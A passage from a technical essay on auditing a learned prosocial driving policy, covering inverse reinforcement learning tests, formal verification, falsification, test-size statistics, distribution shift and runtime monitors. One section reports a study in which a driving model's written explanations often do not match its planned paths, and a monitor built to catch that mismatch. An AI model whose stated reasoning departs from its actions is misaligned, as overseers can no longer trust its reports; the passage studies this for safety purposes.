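The second figure is more relevant to an audit, because people will have to judge what counts as considerate driving. Both figures may be optimistic, because Brown and colleagues scored the simulated tests against sets of reward weights that all had the form the method assumes, rather than against trained driving networks.

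### Why a neural policy does not fit this test

The proofs require a rational car, one that takes only the best actions under its own reward. Koev's policy fails this requirement if it samples actions from its probabilities, since the car in the two-state example then pulls out in front of another car 27% of the time. Always taking the most probable action removes the randomness. But Q was computed for the random policy, so the action with the highest Q-value may not be the best one for a car that no longer chooses at random.

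The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. The declared score has this form, with the individual and social rewards as features, but the learned reward may not. A network could learn to yield to cars from the left and push in front of cars from the right. No single pair of weights describes this behaviour, but the car would still pass a test if both questions involved cars from the left.

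Brown and colleagues reply that the features can be as complex as necessary and that a neural network can learn them. They add that a test may still be useful when the features match only roughly. This makes the assumption less restrictive but creates more work for the auditor, because someone would have to decide what weights the learned features should have. A designer who has chosen only an angle hasn't specified those weights.

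Their most ambitious result is that testing a rational robot in two specially built environments is enough to verify it in infinitely many others. This requires the robot to work out a new best policy for every environment. A trained network applies the policy it already has, so its behaviour in two environments doesn't determine what it will do in a third.

Choosing questions carefully is still useful without the proofs. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* notes that checking a driving policy in every possible state is often impossible because there are so many. An auditor could instead pick scenes in which a small change in the target angle would change the right action, and compare the network's Q-values for stopping and going. This takes far less time than running whole drives. A wrong answer would show a mismatch in that scene, but right answers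 would provide little evidence about the scenes the auditor left out.

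## What can formal proof and systematic testing establish?

A formal proof can cover every scene in a set the auditor defines, including scenes nobody has simulated. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic technique, model checking. A program explores every possible run of a discrete model of the system and either confirms that all runs satisfy a written specification or returns a run that violates it.

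A target angle doesn't fit this scheme because it applies to the average over all drives, so no single drive can be a counterexample. If a car with a 45° target pushes in front of another driver, its rewards on that drive may form an angle of −30°, but its average over all drives can still be 45°.

### Two ways to give the prover something to prove

An auditor can prove something about the averages themselves. With Koev's tolerance of 20°, a 45° car passes if its measured angle lies between 25° and 65°. If E and S are again the average individual and social returns, this means

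S cos 25° − E sin 25° ≥ 0 and S cos 65° − E sin 65° ≤ 0

With the ratio gone, each left-hand side is the average of a single combined reward, so any method that can bound an expected reward can check it. For the prosocial demonstrator, the first expression is 0.68 × 0.91 − 4.88 × 0.42 ≈ −1.4, so the driver fails, as its calculated angle of 8° implies. Regret is the better check, and the same methods can bound it because the score E cos α + S sin α is also an expected reward.

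The other way is to replace the angle with a rule that a single drive can break, such as "do not enter the conflict area while another car is within 20 metres". The conflict area is where the two paths cross, and the 20-metre threshold comes from Koev's social reward.

This rule is much easier to check than a 45° target, but it is a poor substitute for one. A car that never moves obeys it, and two cars that obey it and stop on different arms of the intersection may wait for each other forever. The rule can also be too weak, because it could allow our car to pull out in front of a driver 21 metres away and force that driver to brake. At 9 m/s, the other driver covers 20 metres in 2.2 seconds, while our car, accelerating from rest at 3 m/s², needs 2.6 seconds to travel 10 metres.

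### Exact averages on the grid

For the 7×7 grid, an auditor can take the first way and get exact answers. Probabilistic model checking extends model checking to systems in which the probability of each event is known. Let E_k(s) be the expected individual return from state s with k steps left. Then E₀(s) = 0 and

E_k(s) = r_env(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′|s, π(s)) E_{k−1}(s′)

where π(s) is the policy's action and the sum runs over the possible next states. A drive lasts at most 25 steps, so the program applies this formula 25 times to each of the 12,096 states. It then does the same with the social reward.

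As Koev describes the grid, the only chance event is whether a second vehicle appears, so each state has at most two successors. The calculation therefore has about 600,000 terms per reward, which a laptop can add up in moments. The result is the policy's measured angle in this traffic, without sampling error. Koev instead estimated the angle from runs with five seeds, although he had already used a closely related calculation to find his demonstrators' policies.

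The calculated result is exact only for the assumed traffic. On the grid, a second vehicle appears with probability 0.3 and brakes only when a collision is about to happen. An auditor who doubts that probability can repeat the calculation with others, but would need a new model for drivers who react differently.

The calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because each further vehicle multiplies the number of states by 24. A grid with nine other vehicles, the most the intersection policy can observe, would have 21 × 24⁹ states, or about 55 trillion. Positions and speeds are continuous at the real simulator's intersection, so the actual problem is even larger.

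### Proving what the network does in one step

Step-wise verification checks only which action the network picks for a given observation, so it doesn't require a model of traffic. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call it the most mature class of tools for such policies. The auditor specifies a set of inputs and a forbidden output, and the verifier searches the set for an input that produces that output.

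Koev's intersection policy is a reasonable candidate for formal proof. It has 70 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and three outputs, one Q-value for each target speed. Suppose our car stands at the line while another car, 5 to 20 metres from the conflict area, approaches along a straight lane at 6 to 9 metres per second. The remaining eight vehicle slots are empty, so only two of the 70 inputs vary, the other car's position and speed. The output is forbidden if the Q-value for 4.5 or 9 metres per second is at least as high as the Q-value for stopping.

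The forbidden output is easy to specify backwards. In an example by Marzari and colleagues, a robot must not drive forward into an obstacle, but the printed condition describes a turn scoring higher than driving forward. That outcome is safe, so a solver using the printed formula would report good behaviour as a violation.

To see how the proof works, consider a toy network with one input x, the closeness of the other car, from 0 (20 metres away) to 1 (at the conflict area). Its two hidden units replace negative values with zero, as most such networks do:

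h₁ = max(0, 2x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x − 0.5)

The advantage of stopping over going is h₁ − h₂ + 0.3. The car stops whenever this is positive.

Bound propagation passes the whole range of x through the network at once. For x between 0 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1.5, so the advantage is at least 0 − 1.5 + 0.3 = −1.2. This bound doesn't prove that the car stops, but it doesn't show a failure either, because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which never occur for the same x.

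Branch and bound addresses this by cutting the range into pieces and bounding each separately. With halves, the lower bound rises to −0.2. With quarters, it is 0.3 in every piece, which proves that the car stops for every x, including untested values.

Dividing each input's range into four gives 16 pieces when two inputs vary but about 10⁴² when all 70 do. Real verifiers divide only where necessary and use tighter bounds than these, but the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network. A proof is probably feasible for the scene with one other car but probably not for every possible arrangement of nine cars.

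If the car samples its actions from the probabilities in Koev's policy, every action has some chance, so no proof can show that the car never pulls out, even if the policy is small. An auditor can instead require that the probability of pulling out stay below 1%. With two ways of pulling out and a temperature of 1, the policy meets this requirement if the Q-value for stopping exceeds each of the other two by more than ln 198 ≈ 5.3. The same verifiers can check this simple condition on the outputs.

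Some tools map all the inputs that lead to a forbidden output. An auditor could use them to find the positions and speeds of the other car at which a 0° policy pulls out and a 45° policy does not. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region of a network for aircraft collision avoidance. An approximate method found 91% of the region in 12.8 seconds. A third method, which relies partly on sampling, found about the same share in 0.3 seconds, but with an error of 0.06%. Their benchmarks include no road traffic.

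Step-wise proofs assume nothing about other drivers, so they cannot establish what happens after the car chooses an action. Suppose the car is 3 metres from the line at 9 metres per second and the network picks "stop". Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 8.1 metres to stop, so it enters the intersection anyway. The network passes the test in this scene, although it should have slowed down earlier.

### Following the car through time

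Closed-loop reachability analysis accounts for how the network's actions change later traffic situations. The verifier starts with a set of possible situations, computes which actions the network can choose in them, and moves all the vehicles forward one step to get the next set of possible situations. It repeats this until the end of the drive. If no set contains a collision, no drive that starts in the first set can lead to a collision.

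The verifier also needs a model of what other drivers may do. Suppose another car is travelling at 9 metres per second, and its driver may do anything from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s². The car's possible positions span 3.5 metres after one second, 14 metres after two, and 28 metres after three. A verifier that allows for all these positions will often find that our car could collide whatever it does, because the other driver might do something absurd.

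A narrower assumption about the other drivers gives more useful answers. In Koev's simulator, they follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that computes a driver's acceleration from speed and the gap ahead. Koev draws each driver's settings, such as preferred speed and comfortable braking, at random. A verifier could assume that the other cars follow this formula, with every setting in a fixed range. The proof would then apply only to drivers who follow the formula, so an auditor would need evidence that real drivers do.

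The sets also become less precise over time, because the verifier has to simplify their shapes at every step and always overestimates their size. Marzari and colleagues name this growing overestimation, and the cutting needed to counter it, as the main obstacles. Koev's intersection adds another, because a new vehicle may appear at any step and a worst-case proof has to assume that one does.

A study of a small racing car shows roughly how far such proofs have got. In *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained a dozen networks to steer the car from laser distance readings. The verification tools of the time could handle about 40 laser beams. This is not far from Koev's 70 inputs, but the racing car had no other drivers to deal with.

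Auditors often want to prove more than the absence of collisions. Temporal logic lets them write requirements about the order of events, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A right-of-way rule could require that if the other car reaches the intersection first, our car does not enter until the other has left. Signal temporal logic adds numbers and time limits, and gives each drive a margin. If a rule requires a distance of at least 10 metres, a drive that gets no closer than 12 metres has a margin of +2, and one that comes within 7 metres has a margin of −3.

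A program can search a model for a drive that breaks such a formula, but it must track both the traffic and how far the drive has satisfied each part of the formula. According to Marzari and colleagues, a model that combines the two can be exponentially larger than the original.

The formulas have the same weakness as the 20-metre rule. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must return to its charging station repeatedly, which it can do by never leaving. They propose combining such requirements with an ordinary reward, but say this needs more research. For a car, adding "and eventually arrives" rules out standing still forever, so Koev's altruistic learner, which arrives in 1% of its drives, would fail. But the formula still doesn't specify how long a passenger should wait to save someone else two seconds, which the target angle does.

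Another approach uses a control barrier function, which doesn't require following the car step by step. It is a formula used to prove, from the equations of motion, that a vehicle that starts in a safe region can stay there. These functions are hard to find, so researchers train neural networks to approximate them, and must then verify the networks too. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points to a method whose theorem holds for the exact function, but whose experiments use a learned approximation and skip the check needed to extend the guarantee to it.

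### Safe distances are not social preferences

The best-known attempt to write down checkable rules for automated driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It turns principles such as "do not hit the car in front" and "right of way is given, not taken" into formulas. For a car that follows another, the minimum gap is

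d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. During its response time ρ, the rear car still accelerates at a, and it then brakes at no less than b_min.

For two cars travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h), with a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 34 metres. Halving the response time reduces the gap to 23 metres. Someone has to choose these numbers, and the choice affects how much road the car takes up and how often other drivers cut in front of it.

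RSS makes reasonable assumptions about other drivers explicit, and a car needs only a few measurements to apply it. An auditor could also combine it with step-wise verification to check that the policy brakes in every situation where the gap is below the minimum. The set of these situations has a curved boundary, but the standard input format for verifiers accepts only straight-edged sets, so the auditor would have to cover the boundary with many small pieces.

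However, RSS rules out unacceptable actions but does not rank the acceptable ones. At an intersection, an egoistic car that takes every gap RSS permits and a prosocial car that gives up half of them can both comply perfectly. Koev raises the same objection to RSS as to feasible action-space reduction. But a designer could use RSS to rule out the dangerous actions and the angle to choose among the rest. The angle would then no longer be needed to prevent crashes, which it does badly.

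The limits could also come from data. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) used drone recordings of German traffic to learn a function that scores how unusual a movement is for a human driver. Their planner looks for a route that keeps this score at or below 0.05 and respects hand-written limits, such as a top speed of 13.9 metres per second and a gap of at least 10 metres to the car in front. They report that the planner never violated the learned limit and succeeded in 86% of cases, whereas a conventional search-based planner broke one of the hand-written limits in up to 32% of time steps.

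DRIVE stands for "Dynamic Rule Inference and Verified Evaluation", but its results are measurements on recorded traffic, not proofs. The planner has to keep the score below 0.05, and the test counts how often the score exceeds 0.05, so any planner that solves its own problem correctly will record zero violations. That result doesn't show whether the score captures what people consider acceptable. For example, a planner could keep perfectly to the fixed 10-metre gap, even though at the top speed that gap is less than a third of the 34 metres in the RSS example.

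### Searching for failures

When a proof is infeasible, an auditor can search for a drive that breaks the specification, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification. Finding none does not prove that the policy meets the specification. The advantage of falsification is that it treats the policy as a black box, so the size and type of the network hardly matter.

Most random driving simulations are uneventful. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to train a second program that controls whatever is uncertain in the scene, such as a pedestrian's movements and sensor noise. The program is rewarded for causing a collision and penalized for unlikely events, so it searches for the most plausible way to make the car fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to a car approaching a crosswalk. Searching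 with a neural network found likelier collisions than tree search did, and needed fewer simulations.

A social policy can fail even without a crash. The second program could look for plausible scenes in which the car's action has a much lower declared score than the best alternative, such as a 45° car pulling out when waiting would delay it by only one second. Designers and regulators could watch and argue about the concrete scenes it finds, but the search would not show how often such scenes occur.

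Rare-event simulation estimates how often failures occur. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is inattentive, and the car crashes in 10% of its encounters with inattentive drivers and in no others. It then crashes in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. Estimating this rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million randomly sampled encounters. If the tester makes half of the simulated drivers inattentive and counts each crash as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a crash, about 1,900 encounters give the same precision.

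This toy example reduces the work by a factor of about 500 because the tester already knows what causes the crashes. In practice, a program has to search for these causes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes such a search on a simulated highway, where the other drivers followed models learned from recorded traffic. The program repeatedly shifted the simulation towards the driving behaviour that had led to the most dangerous moments, and corrected the final estimate for the shift. It was 2 to 20 times as fast as random simulation, which is a useful gain but far smaller than the one in the toy example.

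Both estimates depend on knowing how common each kind of driver is. If the tester assumes that one driver in 1,000 is inattentive but the real figure is one in 100, the true crash rate in the toy example is ten times the estimate, and simulating more drives won't correct the error.

Finding crashes in Koev's policies doesn't yet require methods designed for rare failures. His prosocial learner collides in 23% of drives, so ten random drives have about a 93% chance of including at least one collision.

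### How many clean drives are enough?

Suppose such a policy completes n test drives without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 drives without a failure are therefore enough, which at 20 seconds each is less than 17 hours of simulated driving. If one drive fails, the requirement rises to about 4,700 drives. A policy that fails once in 10,000 drives, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 drives and so missing the standard at the first attempt.

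The calculation assumes that the drives are independent and representative of the traffic the car will meet. It also applies to only one fixed policy, so if the developer finds a failure and retrains the network, the earlier clean drives no longer count.

Testing on real roads would require a prohibitive number of miles. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Motional reports 500 miles for TreeIRL, or about 1/550,000 of the required distance.

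Testing social behaviour takes fewer drives than testing how often a car causes deaths, because situations that call for courtesy come up on almost every trip. To show that a car breaks a yielding rule in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters, 299 encounters without a violation are enough. Collecting enough drives to verify courtesy is therefore easier than writing a rule that the car breaks when, and only when, it is inconsiderate.

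### Cheaper checks tend to be less credible

Wan and colleagues compared roughly 150 ways of checking robot policies. They rated each method on availability (how early and often it gives results, and with how few resources) and credibility (how well a high score reflects performance on the actual task). They found that credibility falls as availability rises. The two properties have no common unit, so this is a judgement about types of methods rather than a measured correlation.

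The easier a check on Koev's policy is to run, the less it usually shows about whether the driving is considerate. The implicit reward is easy to read, but it describes the network rather than the driving. Human ratings of recorded drives come much closer to what people mean by considerate, but they are slow and expensive to collect. A finished formal check is easy to repeat and can give a guarantee. Wan and colleagues note that this guarantee holds only where the written criteria, the estimated state and the assumed dynamics represent the task accurately. For an intersection, much of the work is establishing how other drivers behave.

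A check can also become less credible when developers use it to choose a policy. Koev advises designers to watch the measured angle during training, which is a convenient way to see whether λ is large enough. But if a developer keeps a policy because its angle came out right, and the auditor then measures the angle again with the same two rewards, we would expect a good result whether or not the car is considerate. The auditor would need a measure that the developer didn't use to select the policy, even if it takes more work.

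## What happens in situations the demonstrations did not cover?

A policy that does well in the simulator where it learned may do badly in traffic that its demonstrations never showed. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. It can arise in three ways, and each takes a different kind of test to detect.

The car can get into a situation the demonstrations did not cover through its own mistakes, which we can call error shift. Suppose the car is travelling at 9 metres per second and the policy chooses to stop one second late. The car then stops 9 metres further on, with its bonnet in the path of the crossing traffic. If no demonstrator ever waited there, the recordings don't show whether to stay or go. Any closed-loop test includes some error shift, because the policy's choices determine what it observes next.

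Traffic shift happens when the surroundings change. A car that learned where gaps open every few seconds may later drive in a city where cross-traffic hardly ever stops, or in a country where drivers take a slowing car as an invitation to go first. Koev cites a six-country comparison to support the claim that yielding and rule-breaking vary from place to place. A tester can find out how the policy performs under traffic shift only by changing the simulated traffic.

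In reaction shift, other drivers change their behaviour because of the car. For example, people who meet it every morning notice that it always lets them through, and they no longer slow down for it. A simulation can reproduce this only if its simulated drivers learn from earlier encounters.

### The social target covers only recorded situations

Koev's added loss pulls the learned reward towards the social score, but it averages only over demonstrated transitions, so it has no term for the car with its bonnet in the crossing lane. The network produces a reward for any input, including this one, but here the value comes from training on other situations.

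The same problem can occur in familiar situations, because a transition includes an action. If every demonstrator stopped whenever another car was 5 metres away, the added loss pulls the reward for stopping towards its score but doesn't act directly on the reward for going.

IQ-Learn's own loss can also cover situations outside the demonstrations. Koev lists three options for what its value term is averaged over: the demonstrations, a mixture of demonstrations and the learner's own driving, or the first states of each drive. He appears to use the mixture, so training takes account of some situations that only the learner gets into. But the value term contains no social score. In those situations, training can push the policy back towards what the demonstrators did, and a third of the demonstrations are egoistic.

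A partial repair would be easy in simulation. The simulator can compute both hand-written rewards for any transition, so the added loss could also average over the learner's own driving. Koev uses cumulative returns, which makes this awkward because the returns of the learner's drives change whenever training changes the policy. Scoring single steps instead would avoid this problem.

The thesis doesn't show how much any of this matters. Koev tested his policies in the environments that had produced their demonstrations, with the same kind of traffic. Under the heading "Robustness to Environment Complexity", he reports similar patterns in all three environments, but he trained new policies for each one. This suggests the method works in more than one environment, but it doesn't test whether a policy trained in one works in another. He also says the influence zone doesn't transfer automatically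 between road layouts. The declared target is therefore incomplete at a new junction until someone draws a new zone.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a policy chooses wrongly in 1% of its decisions in familiar situations. In a drive of 20 decisions, the maximum at Koev's intersection, it has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake. If it recovers immediately each time, we expect 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 bad decisions per drive. If the first mistake leads to an unfamiliar situation and all its later choices are wrong too, we expect about 2, ten times as many.

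Ross and Bagnell derived a general upper bound for pure imitation, in which the learner copies recorded actions and never drives during training. With an error rate of ε, T decisions and a cost of at most 1 per decision, the learner's expected cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most

T²ε = 20² × 0.01 = 4

If errors do not compound, the bound is Tε = 0.2. For a drive of 40 decisions, the bound with compounding rises to 16, while the bound without it rises only to 0.4. These are worst cases, and a policy that usually recovers from its errors will do much better than the compounding bound.

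*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) achieves the slower growth with an algorithm called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the bound as uTε plus a constant, where u limits how much a single mistake can add to the total loss. The figure of 0.2 assumes that u is 1 and leaves out the constant. At an intersection u could be much larger, since one wrong decision can cause a crash.

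DAgger would be easy to use in Koev's experiments because his three demonstrators are programs, which can label as many situations as he likes. But they would often label the same scene differently, so he would have to use only the one whose angle matches the target. With human demonstrators, someone would have to ask them what they would have done in situations they never encountered.

IRL can also limit the damage if the learner drives in a simulator during training, because it then encounters the results of braking late and can learn to recover. *GoIRL* (2025), which predicts the paths of other road users, presents IRL as a promising remedy for the compounding errors of systems that copy recorded paths. Tomov and colleagues describe the same weakness in imitation-based planners, where subtle deviations build up until the car is in a situation completely outside its training.

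Interaction only partly solves the problem, because the learner can only recover well if the reward is right in the unfamiliar situation. The bounds also measure how far the policy departs from the demonstrator, but to meet a social target, the policy must depart from most of the pooled recordings. A policy with no imitation error would reproduce the mixture of drivers and could still miss its target.

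Koev could measure error shift with the demonstrators he already has. He would count how often the prosocial learner chooses the same action as the prosocial demonstrator, first in situations from the demonstrator's drives and then in situations from the learner's own. Much lower agreement in the learner's situations would suggest that errors compound, although the demonstrator may also be unreliable in situations it rarely visited.

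### Cars trained among polite drivers

The most relevant evidence on traffic shift comes from Valiente and colleagues, who trained socially weighted cars without IRL. Four automated cars shared a simulated highway with 18 other vehicles, one of which had to merge or exit. The other drivers were aggressive, moderate, conservative or a random mixture of the three. Aggressive drivers kept a time gap of half a second and changed lanes regardless of whether others had to brake, while conservative drivers kept a three-second gap and weighed other people's braking as heavily as their own.

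Valiente and colleagues trained cars in eight settings, which combined two manoeuvres with four groups of drivers, and tested the cars from each setting in all eight. They scored each pairing of training and test settings by crashes and by how far the vehicles travelled. Cars did best in the settings where they had trained. The worst results came from cars trained among conservative drivers and tested among aggressive ones, probably because these cars had learned to rely on others to make room. Training among moderate or mixed drivers transferred best to other settings.

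They also tested several older automated car designs among the three types of driver. One socially weighted design crashed in 14.8% of drives among aggressive drivers, 9.4% among moderate ones and 1.1% among conservative ones. Its crash rate was about 13 times as high among aggressive drivers as among conservative ones.

These cars had no learned reward, so errors in a learned reward cannot explain the results. A car trained by IRL could have the same weakness and a faulty reward as well. The 2022 study used only simulated drivers and did not measure how well the cars kept to their social setting. A 45° car that moves to more aggressive traffic might keep to its setting and crash more, or depart from it to avoid crashes, and these figures cannot distinguish the two.

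### Would the learned reward carry over to new traffic?

A common argument for learning a reward instead of copying actions is that developers can use the reward to retrain the policy when the traffic changes. This argument holds only if the learned reward is still right in the new traffic.

Rewards A and B from the earlier two-state example show how a learned reward can fail in new situations. In traffic where the road is clear one second after the car stops, both rewards make the car stop 73% of the time when another car is close. If traffic becomes denser and the road clears only half the time, a car retrained on reward A stops in 60% of its decisions near another car, while one retrained on reward B stops in 98%. This happens because reward B gives the car 2.87 points every time it stops for another car, and in dense traffic it can earn those points repeatedly. The original recordings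 fit both rewards equally well, so they cannot show which car is right.

Recordings from the denser traffic would help, as long as those drivers had the same preferences. If they stopped 60% of the time, reward A would fit and reward B would not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) prove a general version of this in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where "regularized" refers to the bonus for varied actions, not to a social target. They can guarantee transfer only for small changes in how the environment responds when the demonstrations come from one expert, but for any such change when they come from at least two experts whose environments differ enough.

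The theorem's second condition requires demonstrators who have the same reward but drive in different traffic. Koev's three demonstrators do not meet it, because they have different rewards and drive in the same traffic. He could create suitable data by training several 45° demonstrators, each in traffic of a different density. This would be harder with human drivers, because drivers in two cities may have different preferences as well as different traffic.

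The social regularizer could in principle choose between rewards A and B, because it pulls the reward towards specific numbers. But Koev takes those numbers from the returns of whole drives, which depend on the traffic in the recordings. If a stop delayed the driver by two seconds in the light traffic that was recorded but would delay them by ten in dense traffic, the numbers still reflect the two-second delay. A score for each step would be a better guide to a reward that has to work in situations outside the recordings.

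*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures transfer by the worst case in a chosen set of environments. In each environment, the best policy under the learned reward may fall short under the true reward, and the measure is the largest such shortfall. Like the alignment test by Brown and colleagues, the theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which a network's implicit reward may not be.

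The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) says that IRL enables generalization to new states, but warns that learned rewards may not transfer between road geometries or traffic densities. The theory helps reconcile these claims, because transfer depends on how varied the demonstrators' environments were.

It matters whether the reward transfers if a developer retrains the policy or if a planner uses the reward while driving, as the planner by Tomov and colleagues does. Neither would happen with Koev's car. It would drive in the new traffic with its old network, so even a perfectly transferable reward would not help it.

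### When other drivers learn that the car yields

Koev warns that if many cars are certified as prosocial, the remaining egoistic drivers may exploit them. He bases this on research on social dilemmas in traffic and does not test it on his own policies.

A toy calculation shows when exploitation would pay. Suppose a driver who pushes in saves 2 seconds if the other car yields, but loses the equivalent of 8 seconds if it doesn't and both have to brake hard. If other cars yield with probability q, pushing in pays when

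2q > 8(1 − q), or q > 0.8

If human drivers yield half the time and automated cars always yield, drivers gain by pushing in once automated cars make up more than 60% of the traffic. This assumes that drivers can't tell which cars are automated. If they can recognize one by the sensors on its roof, they can gain by pushing in front of even the first automated car on the road.

Koev's measured angle could make an exploited car look better. Suppose other drivers make his prosocial demonstrator (average individual return 4.88, social return 0.68) wait an extra five seconds per drive, with two of them nearby throughout. Ignoring the discount, it loses 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 points of individual reward and gains 5 × 2 × 0.2 = 2 points of social reward. Its measured angle rises from 8° to 33°, closer to the 45° target, and its score under that target rises from 3.9 to 4.8. An auditor would have to check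 waiting times to detect the exploitation.

There is some evidence against the worry. Valiente and colleagues found that the advantage of socially weighted cars over egoistic ones grew as surrounding drivers became more aggressive. But those drivers followed fixed rules and could not learn to take advantage of anyone. The automated cars also shared observations by radio and learned to make room together, which a single courteous car cannot do. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same approach at greater length and notes that overcautious cars are vulnerable to aggressive drivers. It adds that models of human drivers learned without automated cars on the road may not hold once people encounter them.

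The car could estimate the social angle of each driver it meets, as Schwarting and colleagues proposed. *SocialTraj* (2025) does this with IRL and updates the estimate as more of the other vehicle's path becomes visible. The car could then yield to cooperative drivers but not to pushy ones. Valiente and colleagues doubt that this can work in a brief encounter, such as two vehicles meeting at an intersection. Adapting to each driver would also complicate verification, because the car would no longer have one fixed angle. The declared target would have to include the rule for changing the angle.

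### Noticing trouble while driving

A car can also check for unfamiliar situations while driving. One type of detector is a network trained to compress familiar observations and then reconstruct them. If the reconstruction differs a lot from the original, the observation is probably unusual. The car can then switch to a fallback controller, a simpler program that might brake the car to a stop.

False alarms add up over a drive, as errors do. If a detector wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of decisions, 64% of 20-decision drives will contain at least one. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the situations it is meant to catch.

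Such a detector may recognize a strange arrangement of vehicles, but it will probably miss reaction shift. A car 15 metres away at 9 metres per second looks the same as before, even if its driver has learned not to brake. A monitor for reaction shift would have to predict how the driver should react and compare that with what the driver does.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested a monitor that compares a car's planned path with its explanation. They used Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA, which writes a short explanation of its next manoeuvre and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. In 150 examples from simulated scenes, they judged a third of the explanations unreliable, mostly for making claims that the scene did not support. For 26 of the 100 reliable explanations, the path did not match the described manoeuvre. About 27% of the mismatched paths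 were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones, so a mismatch is a useful warning.

The best version of the monitor had an F1 score between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on which language model judged the match. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches the monitor finds. If it raised 30 alarms and found 20 of the 26 mismatches, its F1 score would be 0.71. Yu and colleagues report that false alarms are common and that some unsafe paths match their explanations.

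This approach may be weakest for social manoeuvres. Only 3 of the 8 explanations about yielding were reliable, compared with 40 of the 52 about following another vehicle, though eight is a very small sample. The monitor also doesn't check behaviour against the social target, so a car that pushes in matches perfectly if its explanation was that it would push in. Koev's policy produces no explanations, so the monitor could not check it at all.

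A fallback controller that only brakes does not preserve the social target either, because it makes a 0° car and a 90° car behave identically. The braking could also raise the measured angle through the yielding bonus.

Valiente and colleagues use a filter that blocks high-risk actions and then takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. They chose not to always take the safest action because this could make the cars too cautious. Their filter preserves more of the policy's learned behavior, because the policy's preferences still decide between safe actions. But these preferences come from the same network, so they may no longer match the intended social design in an unfamiliar situation.

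A fallback controller could instead predict the next few seconds for each safe action and choose the action with the highest declared score. This would keep the difference between a 0° car and a 45° car even where the network is unreliable. However, the controller would need to predict accurately how the neighbours will react, which is hardest when their behaviour has changed.

### Testing the angle and the regret under shift

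An auditor could run a shift test on Koev's 45° policy without retraining it, using the original traffic and six changed versions:

- To test error shift, the simulator overrides one randomly chosen decision in each drive.
- To test traffic shift, the probability that a new vehicle appears falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in one version and rises to 0.6 in another. In two more, all drivers keep a time gap of half a second or three seconds.
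- To test reaction shift, simulated drivers become less willing to brake each time the car yields to them.

In each version, the auditor measures the policy's average individual and social returns. For regret, the auditor also needs a new benchmark policy in each version, because the best achievable score changes with the traffic. So does the best policy's angle, which makes the benchmark just as necessary for interpreting the measured angle. These invented results show what can happen:

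| Traffic | Policy | Individual return | Social return | Measured angle | Score at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tested | 4.9 | 0.7 | 8° | 4.0 |
| Original | Benchmark | 4.9 | 0.9 | 10° | 4.1 |
| Dense | Tested | 2.0 | 2.5 | 51° | 3.2 |
| Dense | Benchmark | 3.5 | 3.0 | 41° | 4.6 |

An auditor who compared the measured angle with 45° would fail the policy in the original traffic and pass it in the dense traffic. An auditor who used regret would conclude the opposite, since regret rises from 0.1 in the original traffic to 1.4 in the dense traffic.

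If returns vary as much as they do for Koev's demonstrators, about 1,400 drives of each policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a regret of 0.5. For seven versions of the traffic, this comes to 19,600 drives, or at most 110 hours of simulated driving. Training the seven benchmarks would take much longer, 35 million time steps in total if each were trained as much as one of Koev's demonstrators.

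The auditor should report the largest regret as well as the average. A policy with a regret of 0.1 in six versions and 3.0 in the seventh has an average of only about 0.5, although it fails badly in one kind of traffic. The same table should include waiting times and collisions, because even the benchmark may perform poorly. If other drivers learn to exploit the benchmark, it may keep yielding to them because it receives a bonus for yielding. The tested policy could then have a regret of zero while its passengers wait at the line.

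## Do results in simulation carry over to the road?

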